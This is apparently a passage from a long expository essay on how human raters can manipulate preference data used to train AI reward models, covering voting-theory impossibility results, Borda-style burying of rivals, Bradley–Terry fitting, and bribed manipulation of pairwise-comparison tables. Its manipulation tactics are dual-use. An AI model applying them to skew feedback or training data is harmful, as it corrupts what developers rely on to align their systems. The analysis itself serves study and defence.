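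Rankings offer no such protection. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, an undated page from the same campaign as Smith's paper, contrasts the three-option result with a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. The page leaves out two of the theorem's conditions, which Jennings includes. The full theorem covers any ranking rule for three or more options that lets every option win in some situation and does not simply follow one person's ranking. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes get a better winner by submitting a false ranking.

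In the ten-rater example, the four A supporters can put B last in a strict ranking only by falsely placing the filler, C, above it. With ratings, they can give both B and C a 1, which loses the information that B is better but doesn't falsely claim that C is. A developer who converts the ratings into chosen and rejected answers would drop the tied pair and keep only true preferences.

Strategic raters don't always exaggerate fully. In one of Smith's examples, a voter values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0 and knows that the other votes total either 1, 1.1 and 1 or 0, 1.1 and 1.2. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 elect the first candidate in the first situation and the second candidate in the other. No combination of only 0s and 1s does as well. Annotators on small panels may often be in a similar situation, where a middle score is useful because they can't tell which contest will be close.

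With four options, a rater's best strategy can be to score one option above another that they prefer. Smith describes an election with two liberals and two conservatives, in which a voter expects each pair to finish almost level but doesn't know which pair will lead. The voter's best strategy is to give the top score to the better liberal and the better conservative, and the bottom score to the other two. A voter who prefers both liberals to both conservatives would therefore score a conservative above a liberal they like more. Four answers from two chatbots might produce the same pattern if the two answers from each chatbot are of similar quality.

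A voter has reason to score a worse option above a better one only when unsure how others will vote. A voter who knows all the other votes can always do best by giving the top score to the best option that can still win and to everything better, and the bottom score to the rest. That vote never reverses the order, however many options there are. Smith also thinks that reversal is rarely rewarded. In his simulations with four and five candidates, switching from a simple honest choice of which candidates to approve to fully strategic voting typically changed the value of the result to the voter by only about one part in a thousand. He is an advocate, though, and his analysis concerns large elections, not panels of three or five annotators.

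### When judgments depend on each other

The median's guarantee applies to each score as a separate question. Dietrich and List prove that it can't hold in general when judgments constrain one another. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and agree that GDP is the product of the other two. Each expert's estimates are consistent, but the medians are not. The median output per worker of 106,000 euros and the median workforce of 26 million imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion.

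Their theorem applies whenever three or more quantities depend on each other in a way that can't be reduced to links between pairs. In that case, no combining rule has all of these properties:

- It accepts any consistent set of judgments from each person.
- It always returns a consistent result.
- It treats all people alike.
- When the group divides between two opinions, it doesn't favour one opinion over the other.
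- Nobody can move a result towards their own view by misreporting.

Graded comparisons have this problem. If a rater says that A is better than B by 1 point and B is better than C by 1 point, then A should be better than C by 2. Three raters can each follow this rule while their medians break it:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
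| Rater 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Separate ratings avoid this because a rater may give A, B and C any scores, so the three medians can't contradict each other. Ratings lose this advantage over graded comparisons if raters also give an overall score that has to follow from their scores for, say, accuracy and tone.

Dietrich and List suggest two ways around the theorem. One applies when raters differ only in how generous they are, so that for any two of them, one scores at least as high on everything. With an odd number of raters, the same person is then in the middle on every question, so the medians are that person's judgments, which are consistent. The other is to choose some quantities as basic, take medians only for those, and calculate the rest. For AI answers, a designer could take the median rating of each answer and subtract to get the margins between them. No rater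 can then pull an answer's score towards their own rating by misreporting, but they may still be able to do this to the margin between two answers, which decides which one wins.

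## The view that the combining rule matters more than the format

Ratings are harder to manipulate when combined by a median than by a mean, and comparisons are harder to manipulate when a majority decides a single pair than when a Bradley–Terry fit combines many pairs. In both cases the format stays the same and only the combining rule changes. People who hold this view think this pattern is general, and conclude that designers should worry less about the format and more about the rule.

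The main support for this view is a group of impossibility theorems from voting theory, which show that very few rules for combining either ratings or rankings are strategyproof.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The best known of these theorems is the one that advocates of range voting cite against rankings. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restates it for rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick one winner without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of these features:

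- In some situation, a voter can get a better winner by submitting a false ranking.
- One voter is a dictator, who always gets their first choice among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

Majority voting between two answers is safe because of the last feature.

The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* states the theorem's assumptions that the rule must name exactly one winner and that voters may have any preferences at all. The second assumption doesn't hold for the median of one answer's ratings, which is why the median can be strategyproof even though it has seven possible results. A rater who wants the score to be close to their own 3 must prefer a 4 to a 6, so many of the preferences that the theorem allows can't occur.

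That restriction no longer applies when the answer with the higher median rating wins. Suppose one rater gives A 6 and B 5, a second gives A 4 and B 6, and a third gives A 4 and B 3. B wins with a median of 5 to A's 4. If the first rater, who prefers A, lowers B from 5 to 1, B's median drops to 3 and A wins.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that ratings don't avoid the theorem either. Suppose that, with everyone else's reports fixed, two scorecards from one rater put the answers in the same order, without ties, but produce different winners. Anyone with that order prefers one of the two winners, so a rater whose honest scorecard elects the less preferred one gains by submitting the other scorecard. In a strategyproof rule, then, the winner can depend only on the order, and the result for rankings applies.

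### Rules that use chance

Many real procedures involve chance. A platform may draw pairs at random, send prompts to random raters or break ties by lot. Gibbard's 1977 paper asks whether chance helps, and it gives two simple rules that are strategyproof:

- Draw one ballot at random and choose the answer it puts first.
- Draw two answers at random and let a majority choose between them, using the rankings already collected.

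Under the random pair rule, a false ranking matters only if it changes the majority's choice between the two drawn answers, and then the answer the voter likes less wins. In the example with ten raters, a random ballot elects B 60% of the time and A 40%. A random pair elects B two-thirds of the time and A one-third. The four A supporters can't improve A's chances under either rule by ranking falsely.

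Gibbard calls these schemes unattractive. If the list contained two fillers, C and D, as well as A and B, the random pair would be C and D one time in six, and a filler would win even though everybody preferred both A and B to either filler.

He then proves that nothing much better exists for rankings. Every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of rules that depend on only one voter's ballot and rules that can only elect one of two fixed answers. In each of these rules, when a voter moves an answer up one place, the change can only shift probability to that answer from the one it passed.

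If the rule must also never elect an answer when everybody prefers some other one, the only strategyproof rules left for three or more answers are random dictatorships, which give each voter a fixed probability of deciding alone. Barbera (1977) similarly shows, in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, that a rule that respects unanimity and uses only limited chance is either manipulable or dictatorial.

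Ballots that allow ties are a small exception. A rule that lets a deputy choose between answers the dictator ranks equal first is strategyproof but isn't a mixture of the kind Gibbard describes. He replies that such a rule still behaves like one of his mixtures whenever nobody reports a tie, and he regards all those mixtures as "grossly defective" ways to make group decisions.

A year later, Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, studied rules in which people send any message from a finite list, and asked when each person has a message that is best whatever the others do. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe his result as similar to the one for rankings. It is relevant to real rating forms because their options are also finite, with only 343 possible scorecards when three answers are rated from 1 to 7.

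### Hylland's theorem on cardinal reports

Ratings still seem to have an advantage when the rule picks the winner partly by chance. The argument that reduced scorecards to rankings relied on a ranking being enough to show which of two winners a rater prefers, but a ranking isn't always enough to show which of two lotteries they prefer. A rater who ranks A first, B second and C last may or may not prefer a certain B to an even chance of A or C, depending on how close they consider B to A. Ratings can show this, and a rule could use it.

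The economist Aanund Hylland proved, in an unpublished paper, that letting raters submit detailed scores hardly helps a rule resist manipulation. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. Its only condition besides strategyproofness is unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same favourite, it must win for certain. With three or more options, the rules that meet both conditions are exactly the random dictatorships, which pick one rater using fixed probabilities and choose that rater's favourite, ignoring the rest of the scores.

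The start of the proof shows how the scores lose their effect. Suppose two raters score answers on a scale where each person's favourite is worth 1 and their worst answer 0. The first rater likes A best. The second likes B best, values A at 0.99 and thinks little of the rest. If the second rater claimed that A was their favourite, unanimity would make A win, which is worth 0.99 to them. Honesty must be worth at least as much, so the rule can almost never choose anything except A or B. The way the rule splits the probability between A and B also can't depend on how the first rater scores the other answers, because that rater would submit whichever scores gave A the better chance. Dutta and colleagues then show that the split must be the same for every pair of answers, which gives each rater a fixed probability of deciding.

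A random dictatorship can miss an obvious compromise. In one example, 1,000 voters each have a different favourite, and all of them rank the same other option second. The rule never elects that option, even if every voter likes it almost as much as their favourite.

The theorem has an exception when people never feel differences smaller than some minimum size. In that case, some rules besides random dictatorships are strategyproof and unanimous, and Dutta and colleagues construct one. As the minimum shrinks towards zero, such rules approach random dictatorships wherever they converge. Using a seven-point form isn't enough to create this exception, because the minimum has to apply to what raters feel, and a rater may have finer opinions than the form can record.

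### What strict strategyproofness costs

A designer could give up unanimity and let a worse answer win occasionally. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure how good a strategyproof rule can then be. They rescale each person's values so that the favourite is worth 1 and the worst option 0. An option's welfare is the sum of these values. A rule's score is its average welfare divided by the welfare of the best option, in the worst case over all possible opinions. Range voting on the rescaled values scores 1 if everyone votes honestly. A majority vote between two options also scores 1.

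With three options and many voters, choosing blindly guarantees a third of the best welfare, and either of Gibbard's two simple rules guarantees about half. The best possible rules do somewhat better:

| Strategyproof rules for three options | Best guaranteed share of welfare |
|---|---|
| Rankings, using one randomly drawn ballot | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Rankings, any rule | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Ratings, using one randomly drawn ballot | 0.660 to 0.750 |
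| Ratings, any rule | at least 0.660, below 0.94 |

Ratings therefore do better than rankings here, since one rating rule guarantees more than any ranking rule can. Most of the time, it uses a lottery that Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed. The lottery draws one voter and looks at the value $\alpha$ that this voter reports for their middle option. It elects the voter's options with these probabilities:

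$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{4-\alpha^2}{6}, \qquad P(\text{middle}) = \frac{1+2\alpha}{6}, \qquad P(\text{worst}) = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{6}$$

Reporting a higher value for the middle option moves probability to it from both of the others. A voter whose true value is $\alpha$ but who reports $a$ has expected utility $\big[4 - a^2 + \alpha(1+2a)\big]/6$. This is largest when $a = \alpha$, so exaggerating in either direction lowers it.

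The lottery alone guarantees about 0.618. Using it 71% of the time, and choosing a randomly drawn voter's favourite the other 29%, raises the guarantee above 0.660. But if every voter had the same favourite, that option would win at most about 76% of the time. Few developers would accept that, so the advantage of ratings here has little practical value.

Even the best rating rule can't reach 0.94, because some raters would exaggerate under it. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove this with three voters:

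| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To reach 94% of the best welfare, the rule must elect A at least 54% of the time, so Voter 1's expected value is at most 0.838. If Voter 1 claims that A is almost worthless, B appears to have the highest welfare, and the rule must elect B so often that Voter 1's expected value is at least 0.88. The same exaggeration makes averaged ratings vulnerable, and it works against every rule that reaches 94% of the best welfare.

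Guarantees shrink as the number of options $m$ grows. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give a ranking rule with a proven guarantee of at least $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$, which exceeds the $1/m$ guaranteed by choosing at random only when there are 54 or more options. They also prove that no strategyproof ranking rule can guarantee more than some constant times $m^{-2/3}$, and the same limit applies to rating rules that use one randomly drawn ballot. Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, found a ranking rule that reaches this limit. Half the time it elects a random voter's favourite, and otherwise it elects one of a random voter's top $m^{1/3}$ options. Lee concludes that no better scheme is possible, but the limit doesn't cover rating rules that combine several ballots, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen leave open whether those do better with many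 options.

### A weaker definition of a gain

These results depend on a strict definition of a gain. Gibbard calls a chance-based ranking rule manipulable if a false ranking would help a voter under at least one set of values that fits their true order. *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (Chakrabarty and Swamy, 2013) proposes a weaker standard, in which a voter compares two lotteries by the chance of their favourite, then by the chance of their second choice if those are equal, and so on down the list.

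If raters care about their favourite above everything else, as Chakrabarty and Swamy assume, a rule can come as close as desired to plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, without giving raters a reason to abandon their favourite. For example, the rule could run plurality 99% of the time and elect a randomly drawn voter's favourite the other 1%. Anyone who abandons their favourite then slightly lowers its chance of winning, which such raters never accept. The result doesn't extend to ordinary strategic voters, who do accept that loss. Someone who values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0 would give up a tiny chance of A to stop C, which is the usual reason for voting tactically under plurality.

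### Extremal ballots and the number of points on a scale

Developers mostly use rules that raters can manipulate, so it also matters how strategic raters behave under them. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, study additive rules, in which each ballot gives points to the options and the highest total wins. They call a ballot extremal if it is not a mixture of the other available ballots and does not amount to abstaining. Two additive rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections.

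With three answers on a 0 to 10 scale, a ballot that gives all three the same score has no effect on who wins. The six extremal ballots give 10 to one or two answers and 0 to the rest. Every other ballot that affects the result is equivalent to a mixture of these. For example, scoring A 10, B 6 and C 0 is the same on average as keeping A at 10 and C at 0 while scoring B 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Approve-or-not ballots and 0 to 100 scales have the same six extremal ballots, with 1 or 100 in place of 10.

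A short calculation shows why a strategic rater in a large group would use only these six. One ballot matters only when two answers are almost level, and the chance that it decides between them grows roughly in proportion to the gap in points it gives them. Write $p_{AB}$ for the chance per point that the ballot decides between A and B, and $p_{BC}$ for the same chance between B and C. Suppose the rater values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. Each point given to B then changes the rater's expected result by

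$$6\,p_{BC} - 4\,p_{AB}$$

because it may help B beat C, which gains 6, or help B beat A, which loses 4. If this is positive, every extra point helps and B should get 10. If it is negative, B should get 0. A middle score is never better than both. If a close finish between A and B is twice as likely as one between B and C, the value is negative and the rater gives B nothing, despite honestly thinking it deserves a 6.

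This partly supports the third view, since adding steps to an averaged scale changes nothing for strategic raters in a large group. But the format still affects strategy when the rule always adds up points, because it determines which ballots raters can cast. A Borda count on three answers allows only the six ways of assigning 2, 1 and 0 points, all of which are extremal, and a rater can't give two answers the same score. Nuñez and Laslier prove that among rules that give fixed points to each position in a ranking, those with different extremal ballots, such as Borda and plurality, are not strategically equivalent.

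The equivalence between scales also fails in small electorates, and most annotation projects use very small ones. For example, suppose one rater on a panel of three values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and is the last to score them on a 0 to 10 scale. The other two raters have given A, B and C either 8, 12 and 0 points in total or 0, 11 and 14, and the last rater thinks both equally likely. Scoring A 10, B 5 and C 0 elects A in the first case and B in the second, which is worth 8 to this rater on average. Giving B 0 instead elects A or C, worth 5 on average, and giving B 10 elects B both times, worth 6. The rater does best by giving B a middle score, which an approve-or-not form would not allow.

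With a thousand raters, nobody could use a 5 so precisely, because the totals would vary far more than one ballot could shift them. Even on small panels, though, extra grades may matter little for who can win. *Overstating*, a working paper on the same question, finds that voters in small electorates need not exaggerate, but that adding grades does not significantly change the set of possible winners.

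### Formats under the same rule

The impossibility theorems show only that a rater can gain by misreporting preferences in at least one case, so two manipulable rules can still differ greatly in how easy they are to manipulate. Measuring how often raters can gain requires simulations and real ballots.

The example with ten raters shows that the format can matter even when the rule stays the same. Suppose the designer still adds up points, but raters can only approve or not approve each answer, and they approve those they honestly score 6 or more. B gets six approvals and A gets four. The A supporters already approve A and not B, so lying can't help them. On the 1 to 7 scale, with the same rule, one of them could make A win by lying.

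Nuñez and Laslier's equivalence doesn't cover this case, because it concerns elections in which everyone votes strategically. When most raters are honest, a long scale lets them give moderate scores while the few strategic raters give the highest and lowest. Approval voting removes this difference only if raters choose a suitable threshold for approval. If they approve everything they score 5 or more, A and B tie with ten approvals each, and any one A supporter can break the tie by withholding approval from B.

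The combining rule can matter just as much when the format stays the same. In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) calculate how far strategic voting can move an average from the voters' honest average. They find that when the honest average is near the middle of the scale, the possible results cover a narrower range than under majority voting, which picks the median opinion when voters choose among positions on a scale.

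When everybody in a large group exaggerates on a 0 to 1 scale to pull the average towards their own view, those who want more than the current average $v$ report 1 and the others report 0. At equilibrium, a share of about $v$ must honestly want at least $v$, so the honest average is at least $v^2$. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives a lower limit for $v$. On a 1 to 7 scale with an honest average of 4, the strategic average must therefore lie between about 2.8 and 5.2. The median of the same honest opinions could be almost anywhere from 1 to 7. If slightly more than half the raters think 7 and the rest think 1, for example, the median is 7. A strategyproof median can therefore be further from the honest average than a mean that every rater has tried to manipulate.

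## Whether rankings and comparisons really stop exaggeration

A rater who puts two answers in order can't say how much better one is. People who prefer ordinal formats say this of rankings in general, but with three or more answers, a rater can widen the distance between two of them by moving others in between, and many rules for combining rankings respond to that distance.

### Burying a rival under fillers

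In the ten-rater example, each of the four A supporters honestly ranks A first, B second and the filler C third. Under a Borda count this gives A 2 points and B 1, so each ballot adds one point to A's lead over B. A supporter who ranks C second and B last, a tactic voting theorists call burying, gives B nothing and adds two points to A's lead.

With honest ballots, A gets 14 points and B gets 16. Each ballot that buries B moves one point from B to C, so two such ballots produce a tie at 14, and three make A win 14 to 13.

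Now suppose the list has three fillers, C, D and E, which everyone honestly ranks below A and B. The honest totals are 34 for A and 36 for B. If one of A's supporters ranks B below all three fillers, B loses 3 points and A wins by 34 to 33.

| Fillers in the list | Honest totals, A and B | Points one ballot can take from B | Buried ballots A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 and 16 | 1 | 3 |
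| 2 | 24 and 26 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 34 and 36 | 3 | 1 |

Each extra filler adds ten points to both A and B, so B's honest lead stays at 2 while one dishonest ballot can do more damage. In a list of $k$ answers, a rater who honestly puts A just above B adds 1 to A's lead, but can add up to $k-1$ by ranking A first and B last. A list of seven answers therefore allows the same sixfold exaggeration as a scale from 1 to 7. A Borda count on seven answers gives the same order as the mean of 1 to 7 ratings if every rater must use each number exactly once.

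A ranking still limits exaggeration because it has only one last place, whereas a rater who gives ratings can mark every rival down to 1. If A faces three equally strong rivals and the list has no weak answers, a rater who supports A has to give the rivals 2, 1 and 0 points, and no order hurts all three. Burying rivals requires weak answers to place between them and A, so a designer can prevent most of it by keeping weak answers off the list.

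The constraint also makes burying risky, because the points B loses go to the fillers. Suppose all ten raters rank their favourite's rival last in the list with three fillers, and all put C second. A then gets 16 points, B gets 24 and C gets 30. C wins, although all ten honestly rank it below both A and B. When all ten exaggerated their ratings, the result was a majority vote and B won. Here B would win only if the raters spread the middle positions evenly, leaving each filler with 20 points. Raters who can't coordinate therefore have a reason to exaggerate less that they don't have with ratings.

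Someone who chooses what goes on the list can manipulate the result without false ballots. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes burying and a related tactic called strategic nomination, which means adding a candidate that usually loses to A but beats B. Suppose the list in the ten-rater example also includes A′, a slightly worse copy of A. The four honestly rank A, A′, B, C, and the six honestly rank B, A, A′, C. A gets 24 points and B gets 22, because the copy has the same effect as a filler.

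### Pooled comparisons as one long list

A rater can bury B without submitting a ranking by voting for C, D and E over it in separate comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues found in Arena data that votes on pairs that don't include a target model can raise that model's rank.

This follows from the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Bradley–Terry fit over pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which they define as the probability that an answer beats a random opponent when judged by a random rater. If every rater contributes equally, this order matches a classic Borda count on the rankings the raters would have given. A rater who contributes twice as many comparisons as the others in effect counts as two voters.

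The paper has an example in which this produces an odd result even when everyone is honest. Sixty percent of people value option $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value $b$ at 3 and the rest at 1. Everybody values $c$ at 2. Majorities prefer $a$ to both other options, and $a$ also has the highest average value, but the fit scores $b$ highest. The shares $a$ wins against the other two options add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while those for $b$ add up to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. So $b$ leads because of its large share against $c$, even though $c$ has no chance of winning. If slightly more than one rater in ten falsely chose $c$ over $b$, $a$ would come first.

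Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit ignores how strongly raters feel. An answer's Borda count is the average, over raters, of the percentile at which each rater places it among all the answers. A rater who finds an answer vital and a rater who finds it only slightly better than the next both place it at the top, so the fit treats them alike. In their example of a college admissions chatbot, most customers are well off and mildly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant, but the trained chatbot gives less of it. Those students could give their votes more weight by burying the competing content. Some raters may bury answers for this reason, to express a real intensity that the format cannot record.

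Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's 2023 survey, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, helps explain why false votes on fillers work. One derivation in it starts from the requirement that win counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they hold all the information the data have about the scores. If K beat L, L beat M and M beat K, then reversing all three results leaves each with one win, and the fitted scores don't change. As long as each pair meets the same number of times, a loss to a hopeless filler lowers B's win count by one, just as a loss to A does, and the fitting procedure doesn't flag the loss to the filler as suspicious.

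*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) extends the result that actual and predicted wins match to data with ties, counting each tie as half a win. In the ten-rater example, where every pair is compared equally often, fitting the honest votes puts B ahead of A by 0.41. If three A supporters vote for C over B, the win counts for A, B and C become 14, 13 and 3, and the fit puts A ahead of B by 0.16, even though B still beats A by six votes to four in their direct comparison.

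Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the shares of votes for each pair are also enough to compute the Copeland rule, which scores an answer by the number of opponents it beats by a majority minus the number that beat it. If all four A supporters bury B, B still beats both A and C by six to four, so it wins under Copeland. Copeland is not strategyproof in general, but here it resists a tactic that works against the Bradley–Terry fit on the same data. A reward-model developer would find it hard to use because it needs enough votes on each pair to identify a majority.

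The usual data for RLHF also differ from the theorem's setting. If a project collects only two answers per prompt and never compares answers across prompts, no prompt has a filler. If the reward model could also score each answer freely, raters would have nothing to bury. But real reward models share what they learn across prompts, so fillers can still exist, though they are less visible.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of this in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One labeler strongly disagrees with the rest and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, cares about. In the worst case, this lowers average satisfaction with the chatbot from nearly the best achievable to almost none, however many labelers there are. The proof covers one training method and a worst case that the paper constructs, so it shows that the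 damage is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Overstating a preference by being consistent

A rater can also exaggerate a slight preference for A over B by always voting for A. The proof that a majority vote on one pair can't be manipulated counts this as honest voting, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes that someone with a slight preference for A chooses it only slightly more often than B.

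Suppose a rater's true scores for A and B differ by 0.4 in A's favor. Under the model, this rater honestly picks A with probability $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60% of the time, so A's average lead is 0.2 votes per comparison. A rater who always picks A gives it a lead of 1.0, five times as much. On a 1 to 7 scale, a rater can stretch a one-point gap to six points, a factor of six, so the two formats leave similar room for exaggeration.

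| True score gap | Honest share of votes for A | Honest net push | Gain from always choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 | 20 times |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 | 5 times |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.3 times |

As with ratings, the raters who barely care can gain the most.

Exaggeration in comparisons works best when the rater favours a kind of answer, because they can apply the same rule to pairs they have never seen. Suppose five raters each compare 100 pairs of a short and a long answer. One prefers short answers by 0.4 and, when voting honestly, picks them 60 times. The other four prefer long answers by 0.2 and pick the short ones 45 times each. Short answers win 240 of the 500 comparisons, which gives a fitted preference of 0.08 for long answers. If the first rater picks the short answer every time, short answers win 280 comparisons and the fitted preference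 becomes 0.24 for short answers. One rater in five has reversed the result while voting only for answers they sincerely prefer.

If all five raters were equally consistent, long answers would win 400 of the 500 comparisons. The fit would then reflect the size of the majority but not the strength of anyone's preference. Ratings lose the same information when everyone uses only the ends of the scale.

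Whether consistent voting counts as misreporting depends on how honest people choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly assume that an annotator always picks the answer they value more, and attribute variation in the votes to differences between people, changing circumstances and errors. Under that assumption, consistent voting is honest and raters have nothing to exaggerate. In the model by Kleine Buening and colleagues, honest votes are partly random, so the same consistency is misreporting. Real raters are probably somewhere between the two. If someone wavers between two similar answers because they can't tell them apart, the wavering carries information about the gap, which is lost if they decide in advance always to favour one side. But if someone can clearly see a small difference every time, they are honest to vote the same way every time, and a model fitted to those votes overestimates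 the difference.

In either case a designer can't see the difference, because raters are told to pick the better answer and the consistent rater has done so. Penalising consistency would also punish the most careful annotators.

The problem is worse when one rater covers a topic alone. Butler and Whelan describe the condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957: no group of answers may win every comparison against the rest. If a single rater judges all the pairs on some topic and always prefers one kind of answer, the fitted gap is infinite unless the designer adds a penalty on large scores. An honest rater who wavered would have produced a gap of 0.4. With ratings, the rater could not give any answer more than 7.

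Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the comparisons but changes how they are combined. They fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's votes and take the median of those weights. In the example with short and long answers, one rater's fit would favour short answers by 0.4 and the other four raters' fits would favour long answers by 0.2. The median would favour long answers by 0.2, even if the first rater's fitted gap became infinite.

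Their full method adds caution about weights that the data leave uncertain. With this method, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks as that labeler makes more comparisons. The guarantee requires comparisons that cover the features well. It also assumes that the possible chatbots can have any combination of average feature values within a fixed range for each feature, so a gain on one feature never forces a loss on another. Ordinary annotation projects may struggle to meet both conditions and to record which labeler cast which vote, which the method also requires.

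### Graded comparisons

Plain comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another, which designers often want to know. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from such comparisons, using two groups of people as an example. In one group, half the people would gain 3 from switching from $a$ to $b$ and half would lose 1, so switching is good on average. In the other, half would gain 1 and half would lose 3, so switching is bad on average. Both groups would split their votes evenly. Designers can instead ask for grades such as "slightly better" or "much better", which the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave.

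Graded comparisons bring back the scale, and can leave more room for exaggeration than ratings do. Suppose a rater grades every pair of answers from −6 to 6, the possible differences between two ratings on a 1 to 7 scale, and an answer's score is the average of its margins, including a zero against itself. A rater who favors A, and whose honest ratings of A, B and C are 6, 5 and 2, reports a margin of 1 for A over B, 4 for A over C and 3 for B over C. A then leads B by 1. The rater could instead report 6 for A over B, 6 for A over C and −6 for B over C. The scores become 4 for A and −4 for B, so the lead is 8. With ratings the lead could never exceed 6, because rating B far below C would not add to A's lead over B.

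The inflated margins contradict each other. If A beats B by 6 and B loses to C by 6, then A and C should be level, but the rater reports that A beats C by 6. If the designer accepts only consistent grades, the largest possible lead is again 6, because consistent margins always come from some set of ratings. Operations researchers have studied how well this defence works, because several of their decision methods rely on graded comparisons.

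The best known of these methods is the analytic hierarchy process, which Saaty introduced in 1977. An expert compares $n$ options in pairs and says how many times better one is than the other, from 1/9 to 9. The answers fill an $n \times n$ table, and the options' weights come from the table's main eigenvector or from the geometric mean of each row. Saaty's consistency index is

$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1},$$

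where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the table's largest eigenvalue. It is 0 when all the judgments agree with each other. Practitioners usually divide it by its average for random tables and reject anything above 0.1.

*Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (Strada and Kułakowski, 2022) considers an expert who takes a bribe for each judgment they change and has to lift one option above another without failing the consistency check. In the paper's simpler method, the expert bases the favoured option's judgments on the rival's. If the rival is 3.1 times better than some third option, the expert says the favoured option is 1.2 × 3.1, or about 3.7, times better than it. The expert repeats this with the other options, one at a time, until the favoured option ranks above the rival.

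In one paper's example with four options, the honest weights are 0.27, 0.42, 0.06 and 0.25. Falsifying three of the six judgments raises the third option from last place to first, with a weight of 0.39. It also lowers the consistency index from 0.142 to 0.045, so the manipulated table meets the paper's limit of 0.1 while the honest one fails it. Consistency checks are meant to catch carelessness, and an expert who invents judgments with a formula can easily be more consistent than one who reports real impressions.

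Their second method computes a fully consistent table with the desired order, then replaces the honest judgments with that table's values one at a time, starting with those that differ most. In simulations with 1,000 random tables at each level of inconsistency, it almost always succeeded when the honest table's inconsistency index was about 0.15 or lower. The simpler method failed more often as the number of options grew. With seven options, success hardly depended on how far apart the two options were in the honest ranking.

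The copying method can be detected because it makes the favoured option's judgments an exact multiple of the rival's. Strada and Kułakowski have no similar test for their second method. They suggest keeping outsiders away from the experts and limiting the time for each decision, because both methods require the table of honest judgments in advance and time for calculation.

A briber who pays for each changed judgment has reason to buy a few large lies. Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst (2023), in *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives*, look instead for the smallest total change that brings two options level. One of their examples records comparisons as differences and has five options, with a gap of 3 between the chosen pair. The solution changes the pair's direct comparison by 3 and every other comparison involving either of them by only 1.5, while the weights of the remaining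 options stay the same. A reviewer who looks for extreme answers might miss these changes.

Szybowski, Kułakowski and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method*, repeat this step to move an option to first place. One version ties the favoured option with the current leader each time, which can reverse the rest of the ranking. Another ties it with the option directly above it and climbs one place at a time. In their example, this version brings the last of four options into a tie with the first and keeps the others in order. Across 102,500 random tables with five to nine options, longer lists mostly needed more steps, while inconsistency had no clear effect on the number.

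All three papers test algorithms on invented or random tables, and none includes a person trying to cheat. Manipulation is also harder to detect in AI feedback than in the setting they study. In the analytic hierarchy process, an expert judges every pair, so a designer can check the judgments against each other. This check is impossible when an annotator sees only one pair of answers for each prompt. Recording only which answer was chosen and which was rejected removes the exaggerated margins, but any vote for a filler over B stays in the training data.

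## How far one flipped vote moves a Bradley–Terry score

A vote for a filler over B lowers B's score by an amount that depends on all the other votes. One line of algebra gives the drop when there are only two answers, but calculating it for many answers requires a matrix. The same matrix shows why a vote on two models can change the rank of a third.

### Two answers

Suppose A has won $w$ of its comparisons with B and lost $l$. The fit makes predicted wins equal actual wins, so $(w+l)\,\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)=w$, and solving for the gap gives

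$$\theta_A-\theta_B=\log\frac{w}{l}.$$

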